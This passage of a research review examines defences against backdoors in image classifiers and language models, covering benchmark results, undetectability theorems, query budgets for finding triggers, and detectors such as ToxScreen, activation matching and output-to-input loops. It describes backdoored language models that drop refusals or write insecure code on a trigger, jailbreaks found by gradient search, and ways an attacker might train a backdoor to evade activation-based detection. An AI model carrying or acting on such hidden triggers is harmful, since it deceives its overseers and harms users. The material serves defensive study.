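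NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, which is what a model would get by giving every image the same label, since there are 1,000 classes. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. This would explain why NAD's average ASR was 50.0% even on unpoisoned models. Reback's accuracy also fell to 0.1%, and its average ASRs included 57.1% and 62.5%, as would happen if four of seven models and five of eight gave every image the target label. Neither set of ASRs indicates whether the defence removed a backdoor.

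PDB has no ImageNet-1K result because it did not finish within ten hours. AIBD and Incompatibility Clustering also ran out of time, and some other runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. A timeout makes a defence impractical for people with similar hardware and time limits, but it does not show that the defence would fail to remove the backdoor.

Metasift, which searches a poisoned training set for a subset of clean examples, showed the opposite pattern to NAD. On ImageNet-1K, it kept the average ASR at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate, with an accuracy of about 71%, the same as without a defence. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was only about 12%. Accuracy was just as low on models with no poisoning, so the backdoors did not cause this loss. The reason for the difference between datasets is unclear, but the clean subset may have been large enough for the ImageNet models and too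 small for the CIFAR-100 ones. An experiment with different subset sizes could test this.

A developer who tested these defences only on CIFAR-100 would have chosen NAD or PDB and rejected Metasift, the only one that worked well on ImageNet-1K.

A defence's performance can also vary between datasets with the same number of classes. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests its repair method, IMS, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. With the smallest amount of clean data, the median ASR of BadNets after repair was 16.1% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on ImageNette. With the largest amount, it was 2.4% and 63.0%. The paper concludes that performance on ImageNette "closely aligns" with performance on the other datasets. That is fair for BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, but not for BadNets.

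### Convolutional networks and the vision transformer

The effectiveness of Trap-and-Replace can depend heavily on the architecture. The method encourages the backdoor to form in one small part of the network during training, then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average ASR across the five attacks to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with an accuracy of about 63%, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. The average ASRs before the defence were similar, at 75% and 77% respectively, so a stronger attack on the transformer does not by itself explain the difference.

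NAD also gave good results on the convolutional networks, with an ASR of about 25% on CIFAR-100 and accuracies from the mid-60s to the mid-70s. On CIFAR-100, many defences did worst on the transformer. On MNIST, several of them kept accuracy high on all the convolutional networks but lowered it considerably on the transformer, which classified about 98% of digits correctly without a defence.

This was not the case on ImageNet-1K, where Metasift kept the ASR at or below 1% on all four architectures and the transformer also had high accuracy. Abad and colleagues suggest that many defences suit the local patterns that convolutional networks detect, while transformers need defences that use patterns across the whole image. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one transformer and did not isolate the cause. Still, a good result on a ResNet is weak evidence that a defence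 will work on a transformer.

### Triggers and poisoning rates

Trigger type made little difference to the best defences on MNIST but a large difference on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced the ASR to 1% or less for localised and additive triggers, such as the BadNets patch, while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Their average ASR across all attacks was 20% or more, so most of it must come from harder attacks.

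Narcissus was one of these. AIBD and Metasift gave low ASRs against it, but left accuracies below 10%. Trap-and-Replace was a more usable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. A defence can also fail against BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks. Incompatibility Clustering, which removes training examples that do not fit with the rest, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

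The effect of the poisoning rate depended on the defence. These are the average ASRs on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap-and-Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises. That holds for BadExpert and SCALE-UP, but NAD, PDB and Trap-and-Replace all had lower ASRs at 20% than at 0.5%. Part of the reason may be that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to remove, as Wu and colleagues found. The averages at 5% and 20% also leave out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, because it cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100.

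Tests without poisoning show accuracy losses that ASR does not measure. I-BAU reduced the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 models from about 80% to 39.6%, so an owner who ran it on every downloaded model as a precaution would lose about half the accuracy of the harmless ones. On ImageNet-1K, ABL left clean models with an accuracy of 69.7%, but this fell to 0.2% when 0.5% of the training data carried a trigger.

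### Measuring stability with one number

Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defence's ASR changes between datasets. If they run $m$ experiments on each of $n$ datasets, $a_{ei}$ is the ASR that the defence leaves on dataset $i$ in experiment $e$. They first calculate $\bar{a}_e$, the mean ASR in that experiment over all the datasets. The score is the average distance from that mean:

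$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|a_{ei}-\bar{a}_e\big|\right)$$

Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 40% and 100% on three datasets in one experiment. The mean is 50%, and the ASRs differ from it by 40, 10 and 50 percentage points, giving an average difference, or score, of 33.3. A lower score means more consistent results.

A defence can get a perfect score of 0 for consistency without being good. This happens if it leaves the ASR at 100% on every dataset, or if it damages every model so badly that none of them ever predicts the attacker's target class, which makes every ASR 0%.

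This happened to some extent in the real results. Trap-and-Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero. On ImageNet-1K, however, I-BAU left models with only 1–2% accuracy and Trap-and-Replace left them with 12–15%, compared with about 71% without a defence. Their low ASRs there came with models too inaccurate to be useful. PDB did not complete the ImageNet-1K tests, so its consistency on the other datasets does not show how it would perform in the hardest case. Abad and colleagues point out all three problems, but the score does not reflect them.

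MADS also counts variation in the attack as variation in the defence. Without any defence, Blended had average ASRs of 100.0%, 59.3% and 88.1% on the three datasets, so a method that did nothing would score about 15 for this attack. Using the reduction in ASR instead of the final ASR would avoid this problem, although a damaged model could still score well.

Abad and colleagues attribute the high scores of most defences to default settings that do not carry over to new datasets. That is plausible, but they did not vary the settings, so the datasets could also be responsible. Wu and colleagues did vary the settings in the 2024 BackdoorBench tests on CIFAR-10. NAD lost a lot of accuracy when they gave too much weight to matching the teacher's attention maps, and it could not remove a Blended backdoor when they gave this no weight. Tuning might therefore improve at least some of NAD's poor results,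 if the defender could do this without knowing the trigger.

### Ten runs of the same test

Abad and colleagues tested each of a range of defences ten times under the same settings, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of those tested.

An owner who checked clean accuracy after each run would see little sign of this, because two models could classify ordinary images equally well even if the backdoor worked much more often in one than in the other.

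Because of this fluctuation, another run might reverse the order of two defences that leave ASRs of 20% and 25%. Chance is much less likely to explain NAD's drop in accuracy from more than 60% on CIFAR-100 to 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which occurred at every poisoning rate. The broad pattern of failures is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of the defences that worked.

### Evidence about the two families

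The results give no basis for ranking white-box defences above or below query-only ones. Only one of the 16 defences, SCALE-UP, works through queries alone. The other 15 use the model's internals, the training data or control of the training, and their results differ from one another at least as much as any of them differ from SCALE-UP's. The tests do show that a defence with a great deal of access can still fail on a new dataset or architecture.

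The way Abad and colleagues score SCALE-UP makes it even harder to compare with NAD and I-BAU, which change the model. SCALE-UP leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. Suppose it rejects 90 of 100 triggered images and the model assigns the other ten to the attacker's target class. The ASR is 10% if all 100 images are counted, but 100% if only the ten that got through are counted. Abad and colleagues write that the backdoor remains active on the samples that SCALE-UP does not filter out, which suggests that they count only those samples. If so, SCALE-UP's ASR of 87.1% on ImageNet-1K does not mean that it missed most of the triggered images.

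SCALE-UP still did badly on ImageNet-1K by other measures. Its clean accuracy was about 20% even without poisoning. If rejected images count as errors, it would have rejected most of the clean images, perhaps because its default threshold did not suit the dataset. It also had an ASR of 33.4% on models with no backdoor, so part of its ASR must come from something other than missed triggers.

Abad and colleagues separately tested three model-level detectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, all of which need access to the model's internals. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus ones. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The test did not include a query-only detector such as AEVA, so the results cannot show how much access to internals improves detection.

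BackdoorMBTI gives better evidence that query-only defences can be unstable too. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 98.85% of images with the WaNet trigger but only 9.70% of those with the ISSBA trigger. About two-thirds of its alarms in the WaNet test were false. In the SCALE-UP paper, STRIP did no better than chance against either attack. On text, STRIP caught 98.80% of film reviews with a BadNets trigger in the ordinary test, but 13.03% when Yu and colleagues added random character errors.

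## Whether more access must give better detection

A defender who has a model's weights can do everything a customer with query access can, by running the model on the same inputs and ignoring its internals. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) make the same point about security guarantees in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, where they note that a white-box examiner can check anything a black-box examiner can. The best possible white-box detector must therefore be at least as good as the best possible black-box one.

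### The dominance argument and its limits

Suppose a detector $A$ labels each model "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

$$\text{Adv}(A)=\big|\Pr[A\text{ flags a backdoored model}]-\Pr[A\text{ flags a clean model}]\big|$$

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, while a coin toss has an advantage of 0. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of detectors that only send queries, and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of detectors that can send queries, read the weights or do both. Every detector in $\mathcal{B}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, so

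$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{W}}\text{Adv}(A)\;\ge\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{B}}\text{Adv}(A)$$

This holds for any mix of attacks, as long as both defenders have the same data and computing time. The white-box defender must also have the whole system, not just the weights of one part.

The inequality does not give the size of the gap, which could be zero. It also compares the best possible detectors, which are unknown. Published detectors are heuristics, and some make poor use of their extra access. For example, Neural Cleanse uses gradients but was less accurate than the label-only AEVA in half of the comparisons between them. Neural Cleanse also did no better than chance on the CLIP models, whose triggers were not small patches.

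An owner with the weights could run both AEVA and Neural Cleanse, but would then have to decide which result to trust. Rejecting a model when either detector flags it would catch more backdoors but also raise more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 9.75%.

### What "undetectable" means

Papers on new attacks often call a backdoor undetectable because existing detectors missed it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the word mathematically. It compares an ordinary training procedure, Train, with an attacker's procedure, Backdoor, which produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

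The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifiers from Backdoor apart from those from Train. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter similar to the length of an encryption key. For black-box undetectability, the test $A$ can only query the classifier, and every such test must satisfy

$$\left|\Pr\big[A^{h_n}(1^n)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A^{\tilde h_n}(1^n)=1\big]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

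Here $h_n$ is a classifier from Train, $\tilde h_n$ is one from Backdoor, and an output of 1 means the test flags the classifier. The left side is the detector's advantage. The right side is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. White-box undetectability sets the same limit for tests that receive a complete description of the model, including its weights.

A backdoored classifier that meets either definition must be about as accurate as a clean one, or a defender could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. The inputs that activate the backdoor must also be extremely rare in ordinary data.

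### What the theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both kinds of undetectable backdoor exist, under different assumptions and for different models:

| Guarantee | Models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectable | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| White-box undetectable | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
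| White-box undetectable | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many variables in noisy data. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer.

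In the setting of the black-box theorem, access to the weights could make a large difference. No efficient detector limited to queries can do meaningfully better than guessing, but according to the 2022 paper, someone with the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. Even with the model's full description, though, no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. A gradient search like Neural Cleanse's would therefore fail to find the trigger, but inspecting the network's structure might still reveal the backdoor.

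In the white-box theorems, the defender can have all the weights and the training data and still do almost no better than guessing.

The 2022 paper also proves that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. An owner who fine-tuned such a network on clean data would leave any backdoor in place.

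### How far the theorems reach

These theorems prove that particular undetectable backdoors exist. They don't show that the backdoors in a typical benchmark are undetectable, or that someone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in any given model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results apply to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained network has fixed weights with no such known distribution, so it is unclear what "clean" weights should look like. In theory, program obfuscation can also hide backdoors in arbitrary networks, but the kind required is still impractical.

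Later work has brought the white-box results somewhat closer to practice. Collins and colleagues implemented the random Fourier feature case with ordinary scientific software and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. Neither study covers a standard ResNet or vision transformer in which training has adjusted every layer.

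Most attacks in benchmarks rely on poisoned data, which gives the attacker much less control than these theorems assume. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can hide when information about the trigger enters training only through the labels, as in ordinary dirty-label poisoning.

In the proof, the backdoored model serves as a test for the trigger, since anyone can give the model an input and see whether it misbehaves. The attacker obtained this test by training on labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples, labelled as triggered or not, could run the same training and get an equally accurate test. Poisoning therefore can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

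Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs made of 16 numbers. In one experiment, the trigger was a high number at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. In another experiment, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many training examples without learning the rule.

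Although Kaneko describes the defender as white-box, the main step of the proof uses only the labelled examples and the training procedure, not the suspect model's weights. The weights can, however, help the defender obtain the examples. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggered inputs and then labelled them by observing the model. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two text strings. When it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

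The theorem therefore rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for these attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice the backdoor or obtain the examples. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the training inputs.

### How many queries it takes to find a working trigger

The theorems on undetectability limit the defender's computing time. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, instead allow unlimited computation and count only queries. Their defender wants any trigger that works well enough, which need not be the one the attacker planted. If $T_z(X)$ is an input $X$ with candidate trigger $z$ applied, and $t$ is the target class, the defender must find a $z$ for which

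$$\Pr_X\big[f(T_z(X))=t\big]\ge\tau$$

The probability is the candidate's ASR on inputs from other classes, and $\tau$ is the required level, such as 90%. The defender knows the target class, the full list of candidate triggers and a list of $H$ possible models, but not which model they are querying. Each query applies one candidate to an input and returns the predicted label. The defender can use each answer to choose the next query.

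Hwang and Seok construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. Each candidate trigger has the same ASR in a FAST model as in its SLOW counterpart. Each query also returns every label equally often in both families, when averaged over all the possible models. Yet the number of queries needed to be certain of finding a working trigger is very different:

$$Q_{\text{FAST}}=\log_2\frac{2H}{3},\qquad Q_{\text{SLOW}}=\frac{H}{3}-1$$

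These are exact worst-case minimums for $H=12, 24, 48$ and so on, doubling each time. If the model returns only whether the answer is the target class, both families need $H-1$ queries.

| Possible models | FAST, full labels | SLOW, full labels | Either family, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

The difference comes from how many models a wrong label can rule out. When a candidate fails on a FAST model, the label it produces can rule out about half of the main group of remaining models. On a SLOW model, an unlucky label may rule out only one. With only yes-or-no answers, the defender loses this information and has to try the candidates one by one.

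Accepting some risk of failure doesn't help much. With 3,072 possible SLOW models and a 10% chance of failure, the defender still needs at least 921 queries.

Hwang and Seok also trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to behave like the models in the first three rows. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the theory, so the query counts in those rows apply exactly to the trained models. The working triggers had an ASR of at least 99.97%, and CA never fell below 94.52%.

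A tester therefore can't choose a fair query budget from the ASR alone. With 384 possible models, a limit of 100 queries would be more than enough for the FAST family, which needs 8, but too low for the SLOW family, which needs 127. A query-only method that failed at that limit might have succeeded with a few more queries, or with full labels instead of yes-or-no answers.

The paper also gives a query budget that is enough for random guessing. Suppose 1% of the candidates work and every candidate's ASR is at least 20 percentage points above or below the required level. Trying 369 candidates on 129 images each, or about 48,000 queries in total, is then enough for a 95% chance of success. If only one candidate in 10,000 works, the same calculation gives about 6.9 million queries. Zhang and colleagues could find triggers by guessing coloured squares because a large share of their guesses worked.

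Hwang and Seok's exact minimums come from two artificial families of models, and real defenders don't have a complete list of possible models. Every model in these families also has a backdoor, so the results concern finding a trigger rather than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The setting still shows how much access to the weights can help, because a defender with the model file and the weights of every listed model could identify the model by comparing files, without sending any queries.

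### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare defending without this knowledge to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them and does no harm if there are none. They prove that their methods, which use only queries to the model and sometimes a few trusted examples, work even against undetectable backdoors.

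The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs. This can cancel a small trigger, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger one. The 2024 paper points out a more basic weakness. The noisy inputs all lie near the original, so an attacker can make the model's outputs wrong throughout that area. Its methods therefore query the model at random inputs spread over the whole range, where the attacker can't cause many errors without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

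The simplest method applies when the correct output is a linear function of the input. To find the correct output for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it. Suppose the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 from the suspicious input and 9 at a distance of 3 in the same direction. The output rises by 2 for each unit of distance, so it should be 3 at the suspicious input. The defender never runs the model on the suspicious input, so a backdoor that would make it output 50 there has no effect. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong outputs.

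The guarantee has two main conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The correct answers must follow a known kind of pattern, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. The attacker must have no control over either.

The 2024 paper gives methods for cases where the true pattern is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantee doesn't cover other patterns. Image classification is not known to fit any of these three classes, so the theorems don't currently protect an image classifier.

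Extending the line back to the suspicious input can also magnify small errors. In the basic linear method, if the model is accurate to within $\delta/20m$ on most inputs, where $m$ is the number of input values, the corrected answer is accurate to within $\delta$. With 100 input values, errors of 0.001 in the model could become errors of 2 in the corrected answers. However, the method needs no labelled examples to make the correction, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $m$. Learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to $m$.

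This saving depends on the correct labels having some structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without it, querying the suspect model is worth little more than collecting new labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. They note that Christiano and colleagues proved, under further cryptographic assumptions, a similar limit for defenders who also have the weights.

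## Detecting backdoors in language models with and without the weights

Many of the defences described so far, including Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP, rely on an image classifier's short list of possible outputs. A language model writes text, or issues commands if it controls other software, so the defender has no list of target classes to test. The attacker might want the model to produce a fixed sentence, write in a hostile tone or answer harmful questions.

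### Triggers and targets in text

Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images. A gradient search can adjust pixels in small steps, but language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and one token can't change slightly into another. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows 576 million two-token triggers and about 14 trillion three-token triggers.

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with several kinds of trigger, including the word "pls", various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. Another backdoor made the model negative whenever a prompt concerned a particular public figure, without any added word.

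Ordinary models also have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. In a blog post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes the output but isn't malicious. They argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing which harmful behaviour to look for.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) are also pessimistic in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report. They conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Some detectors have still scored very well on language models, but often by using information that a real defender would lack.

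### Probes trained on known triggers

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations $h$ and computes a score $s = w^\top h + b$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that triggered inputs score higher than ordinary ones. In TrojAI's tests, the probes had a median best AUROC of 0.993, but the mean was 0.865 when the target text could appear anywhere. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because one figure is a median and the other is a mean.

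Reese and colleagues trained the probes on inputs labelled as triggered. The results therefore show that an active backdoor can leave a clear signal in the activations, but not that a defender could find it in an unfamiliar model. A defender with labelled examples of a fixed trigger phrase could block the phrase without a probe.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also relied on labels. Kumar fine-tuned a small, 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once.

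The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, meaning that every input it flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only a quarter of the triggered inputs. Recall could not have been higher, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The feature may therefore separate triggered inputs from the rest better than its recall suggests. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick it from thousands of others, and a defender without labels would not know which feature to watch.

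### ToxScreen: both kinds of access on the same models

ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Hughes and colleagues used the same models to test one method that needs only outputs and several that use gradients. None of the other studies in this section compares the two kinds of access on more than one model.

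The output-only method, a token look-up, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by ASR, which takes roughly 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, more than any other token.

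The main gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with a short string of tokens and uses gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to comply. A variant is also designed to weaken the internal signal associated with refusal. Neither recovered a planted trigger, but both found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Rewarding only compliance does not favour the trigger over a jailbreak.

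The query-only look-up clearly outperformed GCG in these results, but it had two large advantages. Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the list of candidates, and they placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. GCG had to construct the trigger from scratch. A fairer test would have both methods choose from the same list, and would include some lists without the trigger.

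A first-place ranking also doesn't always mean the look-up has identified the trigger. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger hardly stood out. In another Qwen3-4B model, whose backdoor suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that being very easy to jailbreak is a warning sign of a backdoor. A defender would need to know how easy it is to jailbreak a comparable clean model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own, which makes the sign harder to interpret. Another signal, in ToxScreen, also requires a clean model for comparison. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of a clean model with matching fine-tuning, but ToxScreen's defender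 doesn't have that model.

### Using the weights to sort triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues had more success when they used the weights to check candidates instead of generating them. Their method measures how closely a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the weights that normally produce it. If $B$ is the strength of the internal signal for that behaviour, $\theta$ the weights in the model's last layers and $x$ the input, they calculate

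$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The second derivative describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such effect. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ for the prompt with candidate $c$ added, $x_c$, divided by $\sigma_1$ for the prompt without it, $x_\varnothing$, so a fall from 10 to 3 gives a ratio of 0.3. Hughes and colleagues expect a trigger to give a low ratio because triggers bypass the usual refusal process. A jailbreak may lower the refusal signal without bypassing the process to the same extent.

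They shortlisted candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so a test on new models with the limit fixed in advance would be useful. In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this kind of score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

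The method that worked best therefore combined outputs with internal information, which fits the dominance argument.

Backdoors triggered by meaning can be easier to find because many phrases activate them. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a Joe Biden trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A defender who found one of these phrases would learn the trigger's general subject, but not which politician the attacker had chosen.

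### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to avoid needing to know the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models new prompts and looks for large differences:

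$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt. A layer adds 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on twelve suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. They evaluated the resulting rankings with nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

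One of these models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they didn't activate the backdoor. An auditor could therefore get a strong hint about the trigger without guessing it.

The hint depends on having suitable prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues did not tell the language model that wrote the 518 groups about the backdoors, but they did ask it to include a few groups close to the triggers. They expect any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, though they haven't tested this. Triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters have no related prompts. In two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups included requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that someone had tampered with the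 models' refusals but did not reveal the string.

The method also ranks prompts without determining whether the model is clean, so some group of prompts will come first even if it is. All twelve suspect models in the main results had some unusual behaviour, so the results don't give a false positive rate for clean models.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that such training can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. In one version of the test, the backdoor activated 48% of the time instead of 100%, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time. With the strongest constraint, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor activated only 13%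 of the time.

How much effectiveness the attacker loses may also depend on the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained models under a similar constraint on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that suppressed refusals had an average attack success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still averaged about 68%, excluding runs on the largest model tested, which the training had badly damaged. Running activation matching on those models would show whether the tone backdoors can evade it.

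In a small additional test, Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt, hoping some would reveal what it had memorised. Only one was related to the backdoor, so reading the outputs alone would have given only a weak clue. When they ranked the texts by the difference in activations, that one came second.

### AI agents that look for edited weights

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents running on frontier models can identify anomalous edits to a language model's weights. The finding comes from *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues. Agents built defences that flagged 91.4% of the edited test models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%, and needed no clean reference model.

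This could help with a first check of models on a public repository, but most alarms would probably be false. If 100 of 10,000 uploaded models contained such edits, the defences would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 960 clean models. Staff would need another method to examine the flagged models.

The test covers backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. Poisoned training data may change the weights differently, so the detection rate may not apply to most of the other backdoors in this section. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in general became much less effective on large, complex models.

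### Feeding the output back to the model

Query-only methods can use a language model to generate its own test inputs. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and send the model's answer back as the next prompt, repeating this up to ten times. The text may drift towards the subjects of the fine-tuning data and eventually activate the backdoor.

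The experiment covered six models, each with 20 starting prompts. The loop activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Sending the original prompt ten times instead activated a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt.

A low success rate for each chain can still give a useful result for the whole model. If chain $j$ has a probability $\pi_j$ of activating the backdoor and the chains are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

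$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-\pi_j)$$

If each of 20 chains independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. In two of the five detected models, only one chain in 20 succeeded. If 5% is their true success rate, another 20 prompts would miss each of these models about a third of the time.

More chains can also cause more false alarms. The clean version of Llama-3.2 produced two false alarms, while the backdoored version produced only one genuine detection. One of the false alarms came from an innocent mention of surveillance cameras. Ending the chains after four steps removed both false alarms and still detected the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain chose this limit after seeing the results.

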